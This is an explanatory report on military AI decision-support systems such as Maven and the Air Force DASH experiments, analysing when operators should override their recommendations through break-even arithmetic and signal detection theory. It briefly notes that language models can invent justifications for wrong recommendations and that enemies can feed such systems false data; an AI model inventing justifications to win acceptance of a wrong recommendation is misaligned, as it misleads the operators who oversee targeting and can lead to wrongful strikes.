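# When military operators depart from the recommendations of AI decision-support systems

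## What do these systems offer, and what counts as departing from them?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and proposes assessments, targets or plans, leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces have used computerised decision aids for decades, including in air defence. Newer versions use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The operator is the person who acts on the output, and may be a crew member at a console, a planner on a headquarters staff or a commander. Any decision other than adopting the recommendation counts as a departure, whether the operator rejects it, changes it or replaces it with their own plan.

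Commanders point to the human decision as the safeguard. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). This safeguard is useful only if operators notice when a recommendation is poor and have a better alternative.

### A nominated target and a ranked list of plans

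*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts the work of these systems into describing, predicting and recommending. Marking the vehicles in a video feed is description, forecasting where enemy troops will move is prediction, and nominating a target or presenting a best plan is recommendation. A system may do one of these jobs or all of them.

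Older systems follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always produce the same answer, and an operator who doubts it can redo the calculation. When a model has learned from data, it is often hard to trace how it reached its output, so the operator has less information for judging a particular recommendation. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, and they see many cases where the software seems to weaken it.

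Some systems nominate targets by searching imagery, signals or movement data for a person, vehicle or building to attack. One method that Blanchard and Bruun describe compares a person's daily habits with those of people already under suspicion. The operator has to decide whether the software has identified the target correctly, and whether the law and the orders in force allow an attack on it.

The other kind of output is a ranked set of courses of action. A course of action is a candidate plan for a mission that sets out who does what, where, when and with which resources. If a brigade must seize a bridge, for example, the software might propose, in order of preference, a night crossing upstream, a direct assault and a helicopter landing on the far bank. All three could be workable, so the commander has to judge which is best and whether some other plan would be better than all three. The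 option list is whatever the system presents to the operator, whether one nomination or several ranked plans.

Findings about one kind of output should not be treated as findings about the other. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and they discuss target nomination separately from intelligence processing. The same caution applies to experiments, since a crew member's skill at spotting a mislabelled truck is little evidence of how well a staff officer would spot a weak plan.

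### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these weapons from decision-support systems by how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. They also note that autonomous weapons operate at the moment of attack, while staffs can also use decision support earlier, to draw up target lists, and later, to assess the damage.

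What counts as departing from a system's recommendation can depend on the mode it is in. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Doing nothing withholds fire in manual mode but allows the system to fire in auto-fire mode, so a crew that disagrees with the system in auto-fire mode has to intervene to stop it.

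### Where software enters the planning process

Military staffs had a procedure for producing plans and choosing between them long before any software proposed plans. The U.S. Army calls its version the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial guide to Army doctrine, describes seven steps that lead from a mission to a written order.

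The staff receives a mission from a higher headquarters and analyses it, working out what the order requires, what forces and time are available, and what the enemy might do. Onebrief, which sells planning software to military staffs, advertises an AI agent that conducts this mission analysis and then generates several courses of action for the staff to review.

Next the staff develops courses of action. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* summarises that service's version of this step, in which each course must address all the tasks and differ from the others, so that the commander isn't offered several versions of one plan. The Army has an experimental tool for this step, COA-GPT. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe building it in *COA-GPT* by giving a large language model extracts of military doctrine and the details of the mission. The aim is to cut planning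 from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

The staff then war-games each course against the enemy's likely reactions to find where it fails, and compares the remaining courses using the commander's criteria. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes the order. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists modelling, testing and prioritising courses of action among the tasks that AI tools now perform or assist. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include situation updates and fragmentary orders (short changes to an existing order) among the documents that a decision-support system could generate. The commander's choice is the only step between receiving the mission and issuing the order that nobody proposes to hand over to software.

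These systems can still influence a decision before the commander chooses. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns staffs who do not know the planning process well that early errors compound as planning continues. If a machine-written mission analysis misses a task, or is based on the mistaken assumption that the enemy will stay put, every course of action built on it will have the same flaw, and a commander who carefully compares three of them will still be choosing among flawed options.

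### What the Maven Smart System produces

The best-documented system in service is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme to detect objects in drone video automatically. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all U.S. combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport, now use it. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. NATO bought a version in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). American forces relied on the system in the 2026 war with Iran.

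*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, is the fullest public description of Maven. The system gathers satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and reports on one map. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. When a user selects a detection, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, guns or missiles near enough to strike it. The user can compare these by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

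In a March 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, moved a detection with a few clicks onto a board whose columns stand for stages of the targeting process (*Multi-Domain AI*). The software then ranked the available strike assets by criteria the user could adjust, including how well the munition suited the target and how long the asset would take to reach it. The best match could arrive in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, at another stage, commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

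Stanley called the step that picks the strike asset "course of action generation". The phrase there means pairing one target with one weapon, perhaps with a route of attack, whereas a brigade's course of action assigns tasks to thousands of people over days. Palantir's documentation does list deliberate planning among Maven's capabilities, and CSIS describes a 2023 demonstration of an imaginary scenario in which an analyst asked an AI assistant in ordinary language for proposed courses of action. Other products are designed for larger plans. Military Times (2026) reported that Omega, from the start-up Smack, works out how to sequence strikes over a month or two and gives commanders options with the pros and cons of each. Larger plans are harder to depart from, because a staff needs more than an afternoon to devise a different campaign, while a gunnery officer can think of a different battery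 in seconds.

These accounts rely heavily on officials, demonstrations and the vendor's own papers, and they measure speed and staffing. Their most common figure comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used Maven to match the pace of a 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That figure does not measure how good the choices were. CSIS says the system speeds up decisions without loss of judgement, but reports no measure of judgement and no count of how often users pass over the top-ranked asset. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) say in *AI Command and Staff* that the true effect of generative AI on Army planners' thinking is unexplored.

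### Five ways to depart

A fires officer assigns artillery and missiles to targets. In a hypothetical case, the system shows the officer a rocket launcher beside a village and recommends one of three batteries to strike it. Instead of simply approving the recommendation, the officer can do any of the following, roughly in order of effort.

1. Ask for more information. The officer requests another drone pass to check for civilians. This postpones the decision and leaves the recommendation standing. If the launcher drives off in the meantime, the delay has had the effect of a refusal.
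2. Pick a lower-ranked option. The battery in second place may have a clearer line of fire. The change takes a click, because the software has already worked out the details. Adjusting the ranking criteria until another battery comes top amounts to much the same thing.
3. Edit the recommended option. The officer keeps the battery but changes the munition, or holds fire until the road is empty. Now the officer has to know which parts of the plan depend on each other, since a smaller warhead may require a more exact position.
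4. Reject it. Pressing the button is easier than editing, but the launcher is still there. The officer has taken on the problem that the recommendation would have disposed of, and may have to explain why.
5. Build a new plan. Perhaps infantry could seize the launcher, or jamming could cut it off from its commander. The officer needs facts that the screen may not show and the help of people who are busy with something else.

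Late changes to a plan are more disruptive than early ones. American air planners work on a 72-hour cycle in which they match targets to weapons, aircraft, crews and tankers. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, planners can make some late changes but struggle when a commander wants to reshuffle dozens of targets with only 24 to 48 hours' notice. An edit that would have taken a planner ten minutes on the first day can disrupt the refuelling of unrelated aircraft if it is made on the last.

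An experiment that only lets participants accept or reject a recommendation cannot show how they would edit it or build a new plan, which are the departures that planning staffs would most need.

### Why the freedom to refuse is not enough

The software displays only a few of the plans that a force could carry out in the time available. An operator who is free to refuse them all, but has no time to develop another, must still choose from that list or end up with no plan. If the best feasible plan is not on the list, the operator will not find it by reading the list more carefully.

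An officer who checks every target nomination perfectly will catch each civilian truck that the software has labelled a launcher, but will miss any launcher that the software failed to label, because it never came up for review. Blanchard and Bruun make the related point that software that prioritises targets influences which ones the user sees and dwells on.

The measures behind the ranking narrow the choice too. If a system compares strike options by time, distance and fuel, an option whose advantage is that it saves scarce missiles for next month will look poor because the system doesn't measure that advantage. This is a practical concern. Stanley said in September 2026 that the war with Iran had revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions, Defense One reported. The way a system words and arranges its options can also sway judgement, even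 when every fact on the screen is correct. Wood and colleagues count such framing effects among the basic problems of decision support.

Commanders chose from short lists of options long before computers, and a tired staff may produce three near-identical plans without software. A program that drafts ten courses of action in a minute could give the commander more possibilities to consider, and Blanchard and Bruun mention a wider range of options as one of the intended benefits. The number of options matters less than whether they differ in substance, and whether the operator can find out what the software left out and add to the list before time runs out. A commander with a human staff can at least ask the planners which options they discarded.

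### Following and rejecting, rightly and wrongly

Researchers have named two ways people misuse automated advice. Automation bias is following the advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice that is right, or better than one's own judgement. An operator can follow or reject a recommendation that is good or bad, which gives four possible outcomes.

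| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows it** | Sound reliance | Automation bias |
| **The operator rejects it** | Algorithm aversion | Sound rejection |

The table omits one form of automation bias, in which the software misses the launcher and the officer, seeing no yellow box, does not look for it. The officer then has no recommendation to follow or reject. The label "sound rejection" also needs care when the recommendation is a plan, because rejecting a bad plan helps only if the operator has a better one, and a hurried substitute can be worse.

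The table shows why a simple count of departures is a poor measure of officers' judgment. Suppose a system nominates 100 targets, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and two officers each reject 20, departing from the system a fifth of the time. One rejects exactly the 20 wrong nominations. The other chooses at random and so, on average, rejects 16 right nominations and approves 16 wrong ones.

Policy writing on military AI focuses on automation bias. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval of targets could become "a mere formality". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that large language models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations, partly because the models can invent justifications for them. These fears are reasonable, given the harm a wrongly approved strike can do. But a remedy that only makes operators more suspicious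 will lead them to reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell which cell a decision belongs in. Later imagery may show whether a vehicle was a launcher, but no one can rerun a battle to test the plan the commander rejected.

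## When is it right to depart from a recommendation?

An operator is right to depart from a recommendation when they can come up with something better in the time available. In a single case, the operator seldom knows how good either option is. Over many cases, though, simple arithmetic shows how selective operators must be for their departures to do more good than harm.

### The break-even condition

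Assume that every recommendation is either right or wrong, that a right one succeeds if the operator follows it, and that a wrong one fails. Four probabilities then matter:

- a: the system's recommendation is right
- d_w: the operator departs when the recommendation is wrong
- d_r: the operator departs when the recommendation is right
- h: the operator's own plan succeeds

An operator who always follows the system succeeds with probability a. Now let the operator depart sometimes.

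Departing from a right recommendation cannot improve the outcome. The operator does so with overall probability a · d_r, and the substitute plan then fails with probability 1 − h, so the loss from these departures is a · d_r · (1 − h).

Following a wrong recommendation fails, so departing from it cannot reduce the chance of success. The probability that the recommendation is wrong and the operator departs from it is (1 − a) · d_w, and the operator's substitute then succeeds with probability h. These departures therefore add (1 − a) · d_w · h to the overall probability of success.

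The operator's overall success rate is therefore

a − a · d_r · (1 − h) + (1 − a) · d_w · h

and this is higher than a only if

(1 − a) · d_w · h > a · d_r · (1 − h).

Rearranging gives the ratio that the operator has to reach:

d_w / d_r > [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)].

The right-hand side is the odds that the system is right divided by the odds that the operator's own plan succeeds. If the system and the operator are equally good, it equals 1, and departures help as long as the operator departs more often from wrong advice than from right advice. As the system gets better than the operator, the required ratio between those two departure rates rises steeply.

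Equivalently, departures help only if the share of rejected recommendations that were right is smaller than h. If a planner's own plans work half the time, departures can help even when almost half of the rejected recommendations were good.

### What the Air Force measured in DASH-2 and DASH-3

Two U.S. Air Force experiments give rough values for a and h. Both were part of the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week wargames in Las Vegas. Software teams write tools for one part of battle management, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a mission, try them in simulated combat. Six companies, which the Air Force has not named, and one team of Air Force programmers took part in each experiment.

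DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), by a reporter who watched part of the event, describes 45-minute simulations in which the tools produced a ranked list of weapons for each incoming task, often with reasons. The choice could involve several assets at once, such as two weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft and a data link.

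According to Major General Robert Claude in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is far more than a crew could read.

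The quality of the recommendations was less impressive. Ohlund said that the software's error rates were similar to those of people, and that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were viable and valid. A single fix to the algorithm would have raised that figure above 90 percent. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. An operator is more likely to miss a mistake like that than an obvious one, such as a plan to send tanks on an air mission.

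DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with a larger task. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, refuelling, timing and routes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) lists some of the problems: planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

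*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's official account, reports that people took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning plausible output with no basis in the data. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand.

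Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons not to read the result as a fair contest between planners and machines. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them tasks outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The crews worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the operators forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance for its software. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards an executable plan.

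The published accounts of DASH-3 omit the number of operators and plans, the definition of "viable" and the scores of the other tools. Those of DASH-2 give no viability rate for the human crews. The most serious gap is that, for both experiments, the Air Force has published nothing on how often operators rejected or changed a recommendation, or whether they were right to do so. The experiments therefore provide estimates of a and h but not of d_w or d_r.

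Later experiments have not filled the gap. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in one workflow. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a battle manager as saying his team could finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take, but Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

### The condition with the DASH numbers

With the DASH-3 rates, a = 0.97 and h = 0.48, the required ratio is

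(0.97 × 0.52) / (0.03 × 0.48) ≈ 35.

To break even, operators would have to be about 35 times as likely to depart from a wrong recommendation as from a right one. In 1,000 problems, the software would be wrong 30 times. An operator who replaced all 30 wrong recommendations would save about 14 missions, because just under half of the substitute plans would work. Replacing only 28 of the 970 good recommendations would cancel that gain.

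If a is 0.70, the rate for one DASH-2 tool, and h stays the same, the required ratio falls to about 2.5. An operator who caught all 300 errors would rescue 144 missions and could wrongly discard about 277 good recommendations before cancelling out that gain. The required ratio may have been lower still in DASH-2, because people and software reportedly made errors at similar rates. If h was also about 0.70, the ratio was about 1.

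These figures only illustrate the condition. A viable plan is one that could work, which is a lower standard than success. The 0.97 comes from the best tool on data that its makers had prepared, and the 0.48 from people working on unfamiliar problems. The operator's success rate, h, may also differ between the cases that the system gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If h stays at 0.48 where the software is right but drops to 0.20 where it fails, because those problems are hard for everyone, the required ratio rises from 35 to about 84. If h instead rises to 0.80 where the software fails, because it fails on things that people find easy, such as noticing cloud cover, the ratio falls to about 21.

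Fixing part of a recommended plan is much easier to justify than replacing the whole plan, provided that the rest is sound. The 48 percent figure is for plans that people made from scratch, but an operator who swaps one unsuitable sensor keeps the rest of the machine's work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH-3 participant, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If edited plans succeeded 90 percent of the time, the required ratio with the 97 percent tool would be about 3.6.

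### How well language models analyse a mission

A high score on a narrow task is weak evidence that a model can handle the earlier, vaguer parts of planning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Scale AI, tested 20 language models on mission analysis, which precedes any course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, which another language model used to grade the resulting briefs.

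The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58 percent for points stated outright in a single document, 49 percent for points that drew on several facts and 33 percent for judgments that the models had to infer. The models did worst on what the commander still needed to find out (31 percent) and on upcoming decisions (38 percent). Giving them more time to reason made little difference.

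About six in ten of the missed requirements were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief referred only to "willing regional partners". A reader checking that brief for false statements would find nothing to correct. The models also made about four errors per brief in what they did include, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

The 62 percent figure is not a value of a, because a brief can miss many requirements and still lead to a workable plan. It also doesn't show that a human staff would do better, because no planner wrote a brief for comparison. Four qualified planners did grade a sample of the models' briefs, and the grading model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. *MA-Bench* does suggest that an operator should check for what the analysis has left out, especially where the analysis has to anticipate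 a decision.

### Discrimination and threshold

How often an operator departs from recommendations depends on discrimination, which is how well the person tells good recommendations from bad ones, and on the threshold, which is how much doubt the person needs before departing from any of them. The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study people looking for faint signals among noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

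The theory treats each recommendation as giving the operator some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations produce more doubt on average, but the two sets overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(d_w) − z(d_r)

where z converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve. The table shows three hypothetical officers with the same discrimination, d′ = 1, and different thresholds.

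| Threshold for departing | Departs from wrong advice | Departs from right advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a little doubt is enough | 93% | 69% | 1.3 |
| Middle | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |
| High: only strong doubt will do | 31% | 7% | 4.6 |

General distrust lowers the threshold for departing from a recommendation. The suspicious officer in the top row catches nearly every bad recommendation but also rejects most of the good ones, and has the worst ratio of the three. A warning such as "the AI makes mistakes, so be careful" may only make an officer more suspicious of all recommendations, good and bad.

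*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm a missed error or a false alarm does. With this section's payoffs, the formula gives the same expression as the break-even ratio. With the DASH-3 numbers, an operator should depart only on evidence that is at least 35 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. Vague unease will not meet that standard, but noticing that the plan relies on an optical sensor beneath thick cloud might.

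Raising the threshold for departing is a poor way to compensate for weak discrimination. An officer with d′ = 1 could reach a ratio of 35 only by departing so rarely that they would catch about one wrong recommendation in 400. An officer with d′ = 2 could reach it while catching nearly 40 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejecting 1 percent of the right ones.

Officers can better tell bad recommendations from good ones if they know where a system fails. Suppose that 25 of the 30 errors in the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations fall among 40 problems involving bad weather. An officer who knows this and replaces the plan in those 40 cases saves 12 missions that would have failed and loses about 8 that would have succeeded. An officer who distrusts the software in general and replaces 100 plans at random saves one or two missions and loses about 50.

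Evidence from other fields suggests that people are rather poor at telling when an AI's advice is right and when it is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, including dermatologists looking at skin lesions and members of the public trying to spot faked videos. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. People switched to the AI's answer in 34 percent of the cases where it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of the cases where it wrongly contradicted them.

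So once people disagreed with the AI, they rejected wrong advice only about 1.2 times as often as right advice. The ratio is about 2.5 if the cases where they agreed from the start are included. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer always produced the right one and vice versa, so the break-even ratio equalled the odds that the AI was right, about 3.3 to 1. On these averages, rejecting the AI's advice avoided about 10 errors and caused about 14 in every 100 cases.

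Berger and colleagues also simulated having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle each disagreement. This person rejected wrong AI answers less often, in 47 percent of cases, but sided with right ones in 71 percent. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary advice, because right answers were much more common than wrong ones. Overall, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not clearly improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

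People can be more likely to override accurate recommendations than less accurate ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations.

None of these people was choosing a battle plan. Choosing between two options is much simpler, because anyone who rejects one already has the other.

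### Good reasons to depart

The strongest case for departing is when the operator has relevant information that the system lacks. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) reports that in some DASH runs the tools made inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A human would have taken the weather into account automatically. A missing fact like this gives the operator a specific reason to think that this recommendation is worse than the system's average, which is what discrimination requires. If the operator can enter the fact and rerun the software, that may be better than writing a new plan.

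It can also be right to depart from a recommendation when the commander's aims have changed. A 2020 Brookings economic analysis of AI in war separates prediction, which machine learning makes easier, from judgment, which means deciding how much each outcome is worth. A system may correctly predict which strike will destroy a bridge fastest, but that prediction is no longer useful if the commander has just decided to keep the bridge for an advance. The Air Force has begun to include such changes in its experiments. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a 2026 DASH experiment in which the rules of engagement changed during the game, but it gives no viability rates.

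Unlike the other reasons, legal and moral limits apply whether or not the operator could devise a better plan. The operator should refuse an unlawful strike however likely it is to destroy the target, even if the only alternative is to do nothing. The break-even condition applies only to plans that the operator may legally and morally carry out.

A recommendation may also be a bad one if the enemy can predict it. Suppose a force can attack from the north or the south, and the enemy can defend only one side. A northern attack succeeds 80 percent of the time if the north is undefended and 30 percent if it is defended. A southern attack succeeds 60 percent of the time if the south is undefended and 20 percent if it is defended. Software that assumes an unprepared enemy will always recommend the north. An enemy who knows this will defend the north, and the recommended attack will succeed only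 30 percent of the time. A commander who instead chooses at random, going north about 44 percent of the time, will succeed about 47 percent of the time whichever side the enemy defends.

Enemies can also feed the software false information. Defense One (2025) reports that the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, urged that commanders learn when to overrule AI and that simulations include deception. But fear of deception can easily turn into general distrust. It justifies a departure when there is some sign of a decoy, or when the enemy has had a chance to study how the system produces its recommendations.

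### The best reason to follow

When people override a recommendation, their own decision is often worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail decisions in a U.S. city. It found that 90 percent of the judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have done in those cases, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. The judges were experienced, had the right to overrule the algorithm, and thought they had reason to.

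The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, the researchers looked for the cause by gathering information from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended. Adding this information to a statistical model made the better judges' decisions easier to predict and the weaker judges' decisions harder to predict, which suggests the better judges were using relevant facts about the case. The right policy may also differ between people, since a rule against overriding the algorithm would have improved most of these judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse.

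A recommendation that looks strange may still be right. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. War on the Rocks uses the example to argue that commanders will find it hard to trust good plans that break with familiar principles. The comparison has limits, because Go players see the whole board and the rules never change. An odd military plan could reflect an insight or a missing fact, and the operator has to find out which before treating the oddness as evidence against the plan.

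The operator's time is limited too. If a substitute plan takes 19 minutes and the target will be gone in 10, h is close to zero however good the planner is.

People can follow an accurate system without judging it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well but are merely complying with it. If the system started to fail, they would do just as badly as it did.

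### When every option works and the best one is missing

The break-even condition and the DASH viability scores both classify recommendations as either right or wrong, so a system with a viability rate of 100 percent could still leave the best plan off its list.

An operator can compare plans that differ in how much they achieve by multiplying each plan's chance of success by the value of succeeding. Suppose the recommended plan has a 97 percent chance of taking a town with heavy losses, an outcome worth 50 points to the commander. The operator's own plan, to bypass the town, has a 60 percent chance of working, and success would be worth 100 points. If failure is worth nothing in either case, the recommended plan has an expected value of 48.5 and the operator's has 60, so it is right to depart from the recommendation even though the recommended plan would almost certainly have succeeded.

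Software can also suggest an option that a person would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a DASH-2 participant, told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. A tool that searches every service's equipment can correct that habit, but only for the equipment and methods its makers have included.

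## How can operators build courses of action of their own?

An operator who thinks the option list is missing something needs a way to turn a rough idea into a plan that other people can carry out. Software can help in five main ways. The operator can sketch a plan for the software to fill in or simulate, change the limits on a solver and run it again, or revise a generated plan by commenting on it. The operator can also work out a plan by hand and have software write the order, or have software ask questions about a plan the operator already has in mind.

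An invented problem helps compare these methods. A brigade has to take a town on the east bank of a river by noon. It planned to cross at the north bridge, but at midnight a drone shows that the enemy has destroyed that bridge. The decision-support system recommends sending everyone over the south bridge, which is still standing but is a long drive away and an obvious place for an ambush.

The operations officer has another idea. A patrol has reported that the river is shallow enough to wade beside an old mill, which the map data do not list as a crossing. Infantry could wade over in the dark and hold the far bank while engineers lay a floating bridge for the vehicles. Meanwhile, one company would make a noisy feint at the south bridge. If the feint draws the enemy's reserve south, the infantry should cross at once.

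### Sketching a plan for software to detail

Military planners have long drawn courses of action on transparent sheets laid over maps. The drawing shows which unit goes where, and a written statement gives the reasons and the timing. *Sketching for Military Courses of Action Diagrams*, by Forbus, Usher and Chapman, describes nuSketch Battlespace, which Northwestern University researchers built in the early 2000s so that officers could do the same on a screen.

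The planner picks the meaning of each mark from a menu before drawing it, so the system does not have to recognise handwriting. To place a unit, the planner chooses its type, size and strength, then makes one stroke where the symbol should go. A route takes two strokes, one for its centre line and one for its width. The planner then assigns tasks to units and gives the purpose of each task by filling in a short template. In the bridge problem, the officer would mark the mill, draw the infantry's route and give the purpose of holding the far bank as "prevent – enemy – attacking – engineers".

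The software can do spatial calculations, such as finding places out of the enemy's sight or working out which of two units could reach an objective sooner. The planner can make a friendly task wait for another friendly task or for a set time, but not for an enemy task, so there is no way to enter an instruction to cross when the enemy's reserve moves south. To partly work around this, the planner can draw branching panels, like a comic strip, with one panel for the reserve moving and another for it staying put.

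Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, report an Army test of an early version of the sketching tool at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The testers linked the tool to other programs, including CADET, which turned the sketch and statement into a detailed schedule. CADET divided the plan into tasks, assigned them to units, predicted enemy reactions and estimated routes, supplies and losses. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels had four hours of training and split into two groups. One group planned a brigade operation with the software while the other planned it by hand. The next day, the groups swapped methods and planned a similar operation.

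The two methods produced plans with roughly the same estimated duration and friendly losses. Forbus and colleagues say the officers worked three to five times faster with the software, although Rasch and colleagues make no statistical claim because the test was so small. The time savings came mainly from automatic scheduling. Entering the sketch may have taken as long as drawing it on paper.

The officers edited only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in the software's schedule, which Rasch and colleagues interpret as agreement with the rest. That is doubtful, because the officers had trouble understanding the unusually long and detailed schedule, and an officer who cannot follow an entry is unlikely to correct it. The officers also wanted the sketch to update when they changed the schedule, which the system could not do.

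Rasch and colleagues saw no sign that the software made the plans less imaginative. They say this is because the officers drew the overall plan themselves and the software did not restrict what they drew. The result therefore does not apply to software that proposes the plan.

Two teams in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, later used the system to let retired officers enter plans and teach software to criticise them. Dunham, Forbus and Usher also built on it to make nuWar, a two-player war game in which players command their units by sketching.

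### Sketching a plan for software to simulate

DARPA took up sketching on a larger scale in a programme called Deep Green. In its call for proposals, quoted in Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield* (2007), the agency asked for tools that would let a commander create options by drawing and speaking, and would then fill in the details and evaluate the result. It also asked for software that could develop alternatives. Colonel John Surdu, who managed the programme, emphasised the human planner's role. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, he said that people would generate the options and the software would explore how they might turn out, whereas in many other research projects computers generated options for people to choose from.

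The design had three main parts. Commander's Associate would convert drawings and speech into a plan that a computer could process. Blitzkrieg would simulate that plan against several possible enemy plans and produce a branching set of futures. Crystal Ball would compare reports from the real operation with those futures and alert the staff when a bad one became more likely.

Surdu wanted the futures to be qualitatively different. An ordinary combat model would run the same battle many times and report a range of casualty figures. When two forces met, Blitzkrieg might instead produce one future in which one side collapsed, another in which that side withdrew and the winner had to decide whether to pursue, and a third in which both sides fell back with heavy losses.

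For the mill crossing, software of this kind could simulate one future in which the enemy's reserve follows the feint and another in which it stays near the mill. It could also point out consequences that the officer had overlooked. Surdu gave the example of a commander who blows up a bridge, knowing that nobody will be able to cross it, but who may not have considered that this includes friendly supplies. The infantry at the mill would have a similar problem, because ammunition trucks could not reach them until the floating bridge opened.

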